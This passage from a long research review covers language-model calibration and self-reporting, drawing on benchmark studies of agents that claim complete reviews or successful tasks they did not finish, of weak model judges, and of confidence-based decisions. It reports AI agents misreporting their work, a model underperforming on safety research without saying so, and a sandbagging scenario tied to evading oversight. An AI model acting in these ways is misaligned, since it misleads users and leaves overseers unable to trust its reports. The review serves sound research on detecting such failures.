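Agents missed defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because they falsely claimed a complete review. They reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and only 1.8% of the rest. Agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more defects than those that made the false claim, 76.8%, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hardest to find. Disclosure still matters because it lets the reader have someone check the unread files, which a reader who believes the review was complete has no reason to do.

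### Announcing success after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied what agents say about their results, whereas OverclaimBench tests what they say about their actions. The larger of the paper's two datasets contains 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A run counts as successful if software finds that the final state of the system matches what the task required.

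Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "has been cancelled" as false successes and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as honest failures. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks (about one in ten of all runs there), but only 3% in the telecoms tasks. This is probably because the simulated telecoms customer can also inspect the system and act on it. If an airline agent wrongly reports a refund, the customer can't find out during the conversation, whereas a telecoms customer whose phone still doesn't work can tell the agent before it writes its last message. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because it rests on one type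 of task with 15 false successes, and telecoms tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, did so in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The second dataset comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to use shopping, music, payment and other apps, then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Identifying what an agent reported therefore doesn't depend on the wording of its messages. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. These agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. The figure excludes runs that stopped without recording anything and agents whose software always records success.

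The AppWorld records suggest that many of these agents had done too little. Agents that falsely reported success had typically looked up information repeatedly without changing anything, while those that admitted failure had often tried the same change several times. On the easiest tasks, agents averaged 23 calls to the apps before falsely reporting success and 37 before admitting failure. An agent that never tries to place an order, for example, gets no error message showing that it failed.

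### Why model judges miss false successes

A company could ask a second model to read each run and judge whether the task was done. Advani tried this on the customer-service runs with five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. No judge had an AUROC above 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones with any of the five prompts tested. Giving the judges the task's exact requirements didn't help.

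The agents' wording seems to have misled them. Among failed runs, they estimated a much higher chance of failure when the agent admitted it than when the agent claimed success. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet's AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message.

Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54, but that test can't show that they did. The judges had to say whether the task was complete, and every run had failed. The two groups of runs differed only in whether the agent admitted the failure, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

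A simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled customer-service runs to recognize telltale words and word pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. The paper also reports that if 10% of runs were flagged for review, the classifier would catch 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. That comparison is unfair because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could catch only about 22% of the false successes among them.

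AUROC is the better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still does better, at 0.83 against 0.64. But it relies on what false successes usually look like in one kind of work and doesn't verify the outcome. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 or below when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. Newer judges may not solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance when King and colleagues simply asked it whether other agents had succeeded.

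### What developers and evaluators find

Recent Claude models do very well on Anthropic's short tests. Anthropic gave Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 small data-analysis projects with planted flaws, such as code that treated broken measurements as zero, and all three models pointed out the flaw every time. But Mythos 5 was less direct. When a script counted people of unknown age as zero years old, Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user, while Mythos 5 mentioned the zeros but kept them as an existing "convention".

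Another test checked for lazy investigation. Confusing evidence suggested that a healthy computer was faulty, and the model had to leave it in service. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to get every case right. But doing nothing was always correct, so a model that was slow to act could score well without investigating much. Anthropic says this is why the older Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5.

The biggest improvement was in summaries of coding work. Anthropic showed models records of coding sessions that contained clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked for a summary. Some requests included praise for a great job. Anthropic chose sessions from training runs in which the original model had misled the user, to make misleading summaries more likely. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog,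 gives the card's figures as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 does very well here, even though 75% of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. The two evaluations differ in what the model has to notice. Here, a failing test appears in a fairly short record. On OverclaimBench, nothing in the record marks a file as unread, so the agent has to compare a long list of files with everything it has opened. Anthropic warns that its tests of diligence are simple and short, and that these failures are most likely in long sessions.

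Anthropic examined a sample of 886 ordinary uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 by its own staff. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one of the 16, it told a user that a rebuilt revenue report was "verified end-to-end" when it had not run the report, which failed as soon as the user tried it. A Claude model searched the sample for these problems and may have missed some.

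Other developers and outside researchers see the same behaviour. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours in its coding traffic. They also cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, which found that about 23% of the cases where the agent failed its user were inaccurate reports.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 overstated their results when they wrote up attempts to invent a new training method. A month later, it found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that overrates its own work can describe it too favourably without misreporting anything it did. *Covert underperformance on safety research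 tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a different problem, in which GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

### Rewarded for looking finished, or not paying attention?

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to succeed. A grader who sees only a model's summary may rate it lower if it mentions unread files, much as ordinary grading rewards a guess over "I don't know". Training would then make models less likely to disclose such gaps. OpenAI similarly said that its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

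Training could teach a model to misreport its work even if the grader makes no mistakes. If training tasks are short enough that models always do the work they report, a model gets the same reward whether it learns to finish the job or to say that the job is finished. The difference appears only later, when a job is long and saying it is finished takes much less effort than finishing it.

Inattention is the main alternative explanation. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it signed off, it had restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without noticing the change, and then reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The model seems to have recognized a familiar proof instead of reading the one provided. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which Mythos 5 had to search a collection of papers exhaustively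 but made one search and reported that there was nothing relevant. A tool that translates the model's internal activations into words suggested that the model associated the situation with running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left.

In other cases, models seem to have the relevant information. When Anthropic tested models on problems whose answers had leaked into their working environment, Mythos 5 failed to report the leak in about a quarter of cases, even when instructed to. But when asked directly in a follow-up message, the Claude models tested nearly always admitted what they had seen. The translation tool also described Mythos 5 as fabricating while the model was giving a detailed description of an image that wasn't there. Anthropic cautions that the tool can invent things, so its output is only suggestive.

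Inattention can't explain a claim to have read 240 proofs after opening one, though it can explain a few overlooked files. On OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If these claims came from small lapses in keeping track, they should be rarer when agents have left more of the material unread. They look more like a standard ending that a model gives its reports unless something prompts it to check.

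Differences between developers also suggest that training plays a part. All three GPT-5.6 models hid gaps in at least 90% of their incomplete reviews, while the two GLM models did so in about two-thirds. The software around a model could explain some of that difference, but DeepSeek and Qwen ran in the same program as the GLM models and misled users more often. Inattention may also make agents understate their work, but the benchmark couldn't detect this because it counted every run that opened all the files as complete, whatever the agent reported.

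Both explanations are probably right. An agent that doesn't keep track of what it has read still has to say how much it read, and training may have made "everything" the default answer. OpenAI tried to correct o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Those reviews were long but could be finished, so a model that had learned to admit when a task can't be done might still not admit that it had stopped early.

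## Do models act sensibly on their estimates of success?

When a model states its chance of success just before deciding whether to attempt a task, its decision usually fits that estimate. But the estimate is usually too high, so the decision is often bad. Some models also ignore large changes in the penalty for a mistake.

### Nine contracts in a row

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts, one after another, each for a short Python task from BigCodeBench. The model read the task, stated its chance of solving it in one attempt, and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, earning a dollar if the code passed every test and losing a dollar otherwise. It then learned the result and its total profit before the next offer. A model that declined never found out whether it would have succeeded.

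The instructions told the model to maximize profit, decline any contract it wasn't confident about, and treat failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence. Hidden reasoning was switched off, as in the first experiment.

To give every model a 50% chance of being able to do each task, the researchers drew half the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and half from 193 that every model had failed. A series of nine contracts, each solvable or not, can take $2^9 = 512$ forms, and each model worked through all 512. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so they replaced the tasks that didn't fit those two models' results.

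Let $h$ be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts, and $f$ the share of unsolvable ones. Its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

A model that accepts everything has $h = f = 1$ and earns nothing on average, because its gains and losses cancel out. Declining everything also earns nothing, and so does deciding by coin toss, on average. A model with perfect foresight has $h = 1$ and $f = 0$, and earns 50 cents per contract.

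### Accepting less without choosing much better

Over the nine contracts, GPT-4.1's stated confidence and acceptance rate stayed almost the same, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline some contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose.

Profits also rose greatly for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Very little of the gain came from telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. AUROC rose only slightly for most models, didn't improve for Sonnet 3.5, and fell for several smaller models. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, even after a run of failures.

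A model that accepts too many contracts can earn more without getting better at distinguishing the tasks it can solve from those it can't. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance of success to 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and an 80% chance to the rest. These estimates give an AUROC of 0.70, whichever contracts it accepts. If it accepts anything it rates at 80% or more, it takes every contract and earns nothing. If it accepts only those it rates at 90%, it takes half of them and earns (0.7 − 0.3)/2, or 20 cents per contract offered.

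### How a reasonable choice loses money

Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates of success. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and looked in each group for a cutoff estimate, above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

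The cutoffs also show how much a model seems to mind losing. At the cutoff $p_T$, a rational agent doesn't care whether it accepts or declines. If $u(w)$ is the value it places on having $w$ dollars, then

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Suppose a model with no money accepts only contracts that it gives at least a 75% chance of success, where success earns a dollar and failure loses one. At 75%, it is indifferent between accepting and declining. If having no money has a utility of 0 and having one dollar has a utility of 1, then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × $u(-1)$ = 0, so $u(-1)$ = −3. The model acts as if losing a dollar were three times as bad as gaining one is good.

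Suppose the model estimates an 80% chance of success on a contract. With losses weighted three times as heavily as gains, accepting has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model accepts. If its true chance on such contracts is 50%, its expected profit is zero and the expected value under the same weighting is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Accepting was sensible given the model's estimate, but the estimate was too high.

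At an estimated 70% chance of success, accepting is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 to the model, so it declines. An agent that cared only about profit would accept anything above 50%, and at a true 70% it would earn 40 cents on average. Every model in the experiment showed this extra caution, which economists call risk aversion. Risk aversion explains how a small drop in confidence can produce a large drop in acceptance, as happened with Sonnet 3.5. Most of the models became less cautious after losing more than two dollars, a little like people who gamble more when they are behind.

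The researchers conclude that the models were approximately rational and that their losses came from their estimates. Part of their evidence is that the value each model places on money always rises with the amount. But the equation guarantees this for any cutoff between 0 and 1, because it makes each extra dollar worth $(1-p_T)/p_T$ times as much as the one before, and that ratio is always positive, so the result doesn't show that the models are rational. The consistent cutoffs are better evidence, though they mean little for a model that accepts nearly everything, because a very low cutoff would fit its decisions whatever its estimates were.

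The high cutoffs may not reflect a dislike of risk either. The instructions warned models that past failures meant they had been overconfident. A model that adjusted for this could still state an 80% chance of success but act as if it were 60%, and it would make the same decisions as a risk-averse model.

### Other tests of whether choices follow confidence

The models in the contract experiment wrote the percentage and the decision in a single line, so they may have fitted the decision to the number they had just written. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoided this by asking for the two in separate conversations about the same medical cases. If a model's stated probability reflects everything it knows about a diagnosis, its decision should give no further clue to the true one. The decisions did give a further clue, so the models knew slightly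 more than they stated, but the difference was small for the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet or specified how bad one kind of mistake was relative to another. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. The researchers used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for its degree of belief, then used that number to predict its other answers. This worked well for the most capable models, even for types of bet or decision that the researchers hadn't used to fit the method. Weaker models were more likely to contradict themselves, for example by calling an event 60% likely but refusing a bet on it at 2:1 odds.

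Models do worse when the decision is whether to answer a question themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a right answer earned 1 point and the penalty for a wrong one ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least 99% sure. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference. On a set of very hard questions, Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% under the high penalties.

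When the researchers applied the correct cutoff to the confidence each of ten models had stated, all ten lost less but still did worse than if they had always abstained. So these models failed to act on their estimates, and the estimates were also too high.

This result is compatible with the contract experiment, where the stakes never changed. A model can keep to a consistent cutoff and still fail to move it when mistakes are penalized more heavily. The result is harder to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder, whose strongest models did respond when the stakes changed. One possible reason for the difference is that training has given models a habit of answering questions, which wouldn't affect a decision about someone else's kidney test. The studies also tested different models, and several of those that ignored the penalties were small, such as GPT-5-nano.

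*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models how confident they were in an earlier answer, then let them commit to it or abstain. Their confidence was more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was right. The link between confidence and choice may be weaker when models aren't asked to state their confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and found that they did use their own confidence to decide, but only weakly. The effect was stronger in newer models.

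### Too little confidence also costs money

Overconfidence isn't the only way to lose. For *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), six models estimated their chance of completing each of 93 software repairs, and a formula turned the estimates into bids for the work. A model would be paid only for a success and would lose $2 for a failure. To break even, it had to charge

$$\frac{\text{cost of running the model} + 2 \times (1-p)}{p}$$

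where $p$ is its estimated chance of success. The most a buyer would pay was a random amount between zero and one dollar.

GPT-5.2 estimated its chance of success at 63.2% on average but completed 80.6% of the repairs. At 63.2%, the formula gives a price of at least $1.16, more than any buyer would pay. GPT-5.2 won only 5% of the auctions and earned 0.6 cents per task. It would have earned roughly 10 cents per task if it had estimated 80.6% every time, and 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which repairs it could do.

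Fradkin and Krishnan also showed the models a summary of their results on the other tasks. This cut the average calibration error from 0.107 to 0.062 but did not raise average profit, which went from 8.5 cents to 8.2. A record of past results can correct a model's general level of confidence but gives little help in judging the next task.

### A wrong belief and a won game

With a contract, a bad estimate leads directly to a bad decision, but in other settings a model can succeed for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, studied this with a variant of chess in which each player can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where that piece was.

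The table shows captures of a piece that the model had rated at least 50% likely to be the royal one.

| Model | Captures at 50% or more | Captures of the royal piece |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with room for longer output | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 |

A calibrated model would be right in at least half of such cases. Flash-Lite was right far less often, but it was also the worst calibrated of the 15 models on ConfidenceBench, so it doesn't represent the others well. The samples for the other models are too small to rank them reliably.

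In one game, Flash-Lite gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20% of holding the royal piece, and gave a third square none. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the royal one, and the model won. Judged only by its result, this would count as good play.

The 61 wrong captures weren't necessarily bad moves, because taking a piece is often worthwhile in chess whether or not it is royal. Flash-Lite's moves also seem to have had little to do with its stated beliefs. Of 91 captures that Joshi checked, only 24 were on a square the model had named as a candidate, about what chance would produce. The model's mistake was to state high confidence about where the royal piece was, when it couldn't easily have done better at finding it. In these games, all against one fixed computer opponent, no method Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracker,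 reliably beat treating the opponent's pieces as equally likely to be royal once the royal piece could have moved.

### Overconfidence as a check on dangerous systems

Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence currently limits some of the risks from AI. Many harmful plans, such as evading human oversight or gaining control of resources, involve actions that backfire if they fail, often by alerting people. A system that overrates its chances will tend to act too early, fail and be noticed, while one that knows its limits could wait until it was likely to succeed. The same applies to a person misusing a model, who may be caught if an attempt fails.

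The paper applies the argument to sandbagging, deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test. Suppose a model wants to score 50% and believes it can solve 90% of the questions, but can really solve only 60%. It would try its best on about 56 of 100 questions, expecting 50 right answers, and fail the rest on purpose. It would get only about 33 right, which is far enough below its target that the score might reveal the sandbagging.

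If this is right, better calibration would make models more useful but also remove a safeguard. The contract experiment suggests the safeguard could weaken even before calibration improves, since the Sonnet models learned to avoid losses while still overconfident. The safeguard also depends on early failures being visible and survivable. When a single failed attempt does serious damage, an overconfident system is more dangerous than a cautious one.

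### Longer tasks and no record of results

The contract experiment is only a small step towards such situations, because each task took one reply and the models couldn't reason before deciding. Nobody has repeated it with tasks that take hours, where an agent also has to decide when to give up and may have worked for a long time before it learns that it has failed. Barkan and colleagues suggest using multi-step tasks, which would also let models reason.

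The models also had unusually good feedback. They learned right after each accepted contract whether they had succeeded, and the instructions told them what to conclude from a failure. A deployed agent may start each job with no memory of the last one, or never hear that its work was faulty. Only the first of the nine contracts put the models in a similar position, and even then they had been warned that some tasks were very hard. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the Sonnet models would become more careful without the feedback and the warnings.

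## Do larger and newer models know their limits better?

Larger and newer models tend to be better calibrated, but much of the improvement comes from getting more answers right, and less from stating lower confidence. They don't consistently abstain more when they don't know the answer.

### Size trends in the 2022 Anthropic models

Kadavath and colleagues compared four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same design and were trained on 850 billion tokens of text, so they differed mainly in size.

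On BIG-Bench, larger models had lower calibration error, both when choosing among lettered options and when judging a single answer true or false. Earlier work had found that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, but Kadavath and colleagues saw no such decline when the models could see the options before choosing. They also trained models to predict P(IK) on trivia questions and tested them on arithmetic, programming and guessing the last word of a passage. The AUROC of these predictions generally rose with model size.

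Answers to which a model gave a P(True) above 50% were right more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models improve faster at judging answers than at producing them. But the gap can grow even if judgement doesn't improve. Suppose a smaller and a larger model each rate 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones as likely to be true. If the smaller model gets 10% of questions right, 18% of the answers it rates as likely to be true are right, which is 8 points above its overall accuracy. If the larger model gets 40% right, the figure is 57%, which is 17 points above its overall accuracy.

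The Brier score has the opposite problem. It didn't fall with model size on programming problems, because the smallest models almost never wrote working code and could score well by rejecting every solution.

Later results on model size are mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated when answers were grouped by meaning. After post-training, the larger model was better calibrated in all three families that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

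### Fewer abstentions and more wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models, and models with more training to follow instructions, avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. This seems to contradict the Anthropic study.

Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues measured probabilities, mostly in base models that had to answer every question. Zhou and colleagues counted what models did when they could avoid answering. For example, a small model might get 20 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and avoid 50, while a larger one gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and avoids 5. The larger model gives 15 more wrong answers, but its internal probabilities might still separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than the small model's,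 even though it doesn't use them to decide when to avoid answering. A weak model may also avoid a question because it doesn't understand it, which isn't a sign of self-knowledge.

The same pattern appears in more recent models. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, notes that more capable models tend to have higher hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, and that GPT-5.4's rate is higher than GPT-5.2's. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't right:

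$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{abstained}}$$

This rate can rise even if a model gives no more wrong answers than before. If the small model in the example learned the answers to 10 of the questions it had avoided, it would still give 30 wrong answers, but its rate would rise from 38% to 43%. So part of this trend may come from how the rate is calculated. The trend also isn't universal, since GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini. How readily a model answers seems to depend more on what its developer trained it to do than on how capable it is.

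### Humanity's Last Exam

The longest-running public comparison of models' stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the test and describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The model writes out its reasoning, a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then compares the answer with the answer key.

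The table combines that paper's results with later ones from Scale's leaderboard. The leaderboard's February 2026 figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article, and its May figures come from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last two rows show the leading models in the newest table in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The final column is the sum of the two before it.

| Model | Results from | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
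|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | First results, 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First results, 2025 | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First results, 2025 | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| o1 | First results, 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later in 2025 | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | Later in 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Nova Pro | February 2026 | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
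| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Second-ranked model | Late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Top-ranked model | Late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

Accuracy has risen greatly and calibration error has roughly halved, but the error is still large and doesn't fall steadily as accuracy rises. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 20 points more accurate than GPT-5 but had the same calibration error.

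### Why the error can fall without humbler models

A model's average overconfidence can't exceed its RMS calibration error. When a researcher averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, positive and negative gaps cancel out. They don't cancel in the RMS error. Therefore

$$\text{average confidence} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} + \text{RMS error}$$

Nova Pro's average confidence can be at most about 84%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at most about 96%. Gemini's error is 30 points lower, but its average confidence may well be higher. A model that stated 90% confidence on every question would have an error of 86 points at Nova Pro's accuracy and 44 points at Gemini's, so the error can fall without the model knowing its limits any better.

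Google's models come close to this pattern. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 41 points and the error fell by 38, which is roughly what would happen if each version had stated about 95% confidence on nearly every question. The two published figures aren't enough to prove this, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 98% confidence on Sánchez's chart questions and got 84% of them right.

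OpenAI's models became less confident between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The published figures limit what each model's average confidence could have been. The gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is a fraction between 0 and 1, so squaring it can't make it larger, and the average gap must be at least the square of the RMS error. For GPT-4o that is $0.89^2$, or 79 points. Even if GPT-4o was underconfident on the few questions it got right, its average confidence must have been at least about 77%. GPT-5's was at most about 75%. These limits guarantee only a small drop, though the true drop could be much bigger.

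Models with similar accuracy can also have very different calibration errors. In the August 2025 table for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, one model had 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21.6% accuracy and an error of 72. In the newest table, the second-ranked model has an error of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro has an error of 51 at almost the same accuracy. Accuracy can't explain these differences, so training probably does.

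### Some new models are underconfident

RMS error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For the first models on HLE, the error had to be mostly overconfidence, since the average confidence of a model that gets 3% of questions right can't be far below its accuracy. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the figures are consistent with an average confidence anywhere from 6% to 82%.

That possibility is worth taking seriously because Kirgis, Stephan Rabanser and others at Princeton found underconfidence in closely related models. They gave models a benchmark of general reasoning and web search, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at the end of each attempt. Older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were overconfident at every level, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were underconfident. When GPT-5.4 stated 25% confidence, it was right about 75% of the time.

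Kirgis suspects that OpenAI noticed its earlier models' overconfidence and overcorrected. A gap of 50 points is a serious calibration failure whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. A user who relied on GPT-5.4's confidence estimates would throw away many good answers.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than guessing. People made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to review.

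This screening would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If an examiner keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, the model will state 90% confidence on that test and get none right. The effect is strongest for the models used in the screening and for others that make the same mistakes. Newer models weren't used, which probably explains some of the improvement since the first results. The screening can't explain differences between models that came out later.

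HLE also contains wrong answer keys. In July 2025, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by models and a final decision by their own experts. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689.

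One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the drafts would be accepted if both models were the same. The answer in the key was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny numerical differences between computer operations, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%. A model that answered 100% with high confidence would have counted as confidently wrong.

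The table shows what the corrections did to three models' results on HLE's text-only questions.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Error, original | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |

On questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. In each case, the error fell by nearly as much as accuracy rose. The models' average confidence on the full set barely changed, so they looked better calibrated mainly because the examiners had stopped marking right answers wrong.

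Zhai and colleagues may have overstated the benefit of the corrections a little. They used models' answers to help find suspect questions, which makes it easier to catch answer keys that mark right answers wrong than keys that mark wrong answers right. Even so, errors of 32 to 49 on the corrected set are large.

When a question's wording was faulty, models stated 2 to 11 points less confidence on the original than on the repaired version. They apparently detected some sign that something was wrong.

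In September 2026, Scale Labs announced a new version of the test, HLE-Rolling, which includes corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Those two changes push measured overconfidence in opposite directions, so its results won't be directly comparable with the old ones. Scale Labs also ranks models by accuracy on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, but lists no calibration errors for it.

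### Small and large models on terminal tasks

HLE measures a model's confidence after it answers. Suvarna and colleagues measured confidence before any work began, comparing GLM-5.2 with two models of about 9 billion parameters. These were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The tasks came from the two sets described earlier, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. The average predictions in the table are the success rates plus the published gaps.

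| Model | Success on TBLite | Average prediction | Gap | Success on harder set | Average prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 | 22% | 63% | 41 |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident model on both sets, but it also made the highest predictions. The gap between its predictions and its results is smaller than Qwen's because it completed far more tasks. In one task, which involved a web service with login tokens, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

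All three models predicted lower success on the second set, which was harder. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by 24 points between the sets, and its average prediction fell by 22. This is much better than giving the same prediction for every task, and it is why the gaps between predicted and actual success widened by only 2 or 3 points.

A model can recognize that a whole set of tasks is harder without recognizing which ones it will fail. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen. Subtracting a model's average overconfidence from every prediction lowers its Brier score by the square of that amount, which would leave the three models at about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. If each model had predicted its own overall success rate for every task, the scores would have been 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. So there is little sign here that even GLM-5.2 could tell its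 future successes from its failures, although spread-out predictions can score poorly even when they rank the tasks well, as Model C's did.

The larger model, GLM-5.2, was better at recognizing successful attempts. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 of Qwen's attempts at every TBLite task and had it pick the one most likely to have succeeded. Picking at random would succeed on 42% of tasks, and a perfect judge would succeed on 85%. Qwen's choices succeeded on 54%, Tmax-9B's on 55% and GLM-5.2's on 65%. GLM-5.2 was judging another model's work, so this is evidence of better judgement in general, not specifically of better self-knowledge.

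### What improves with capability

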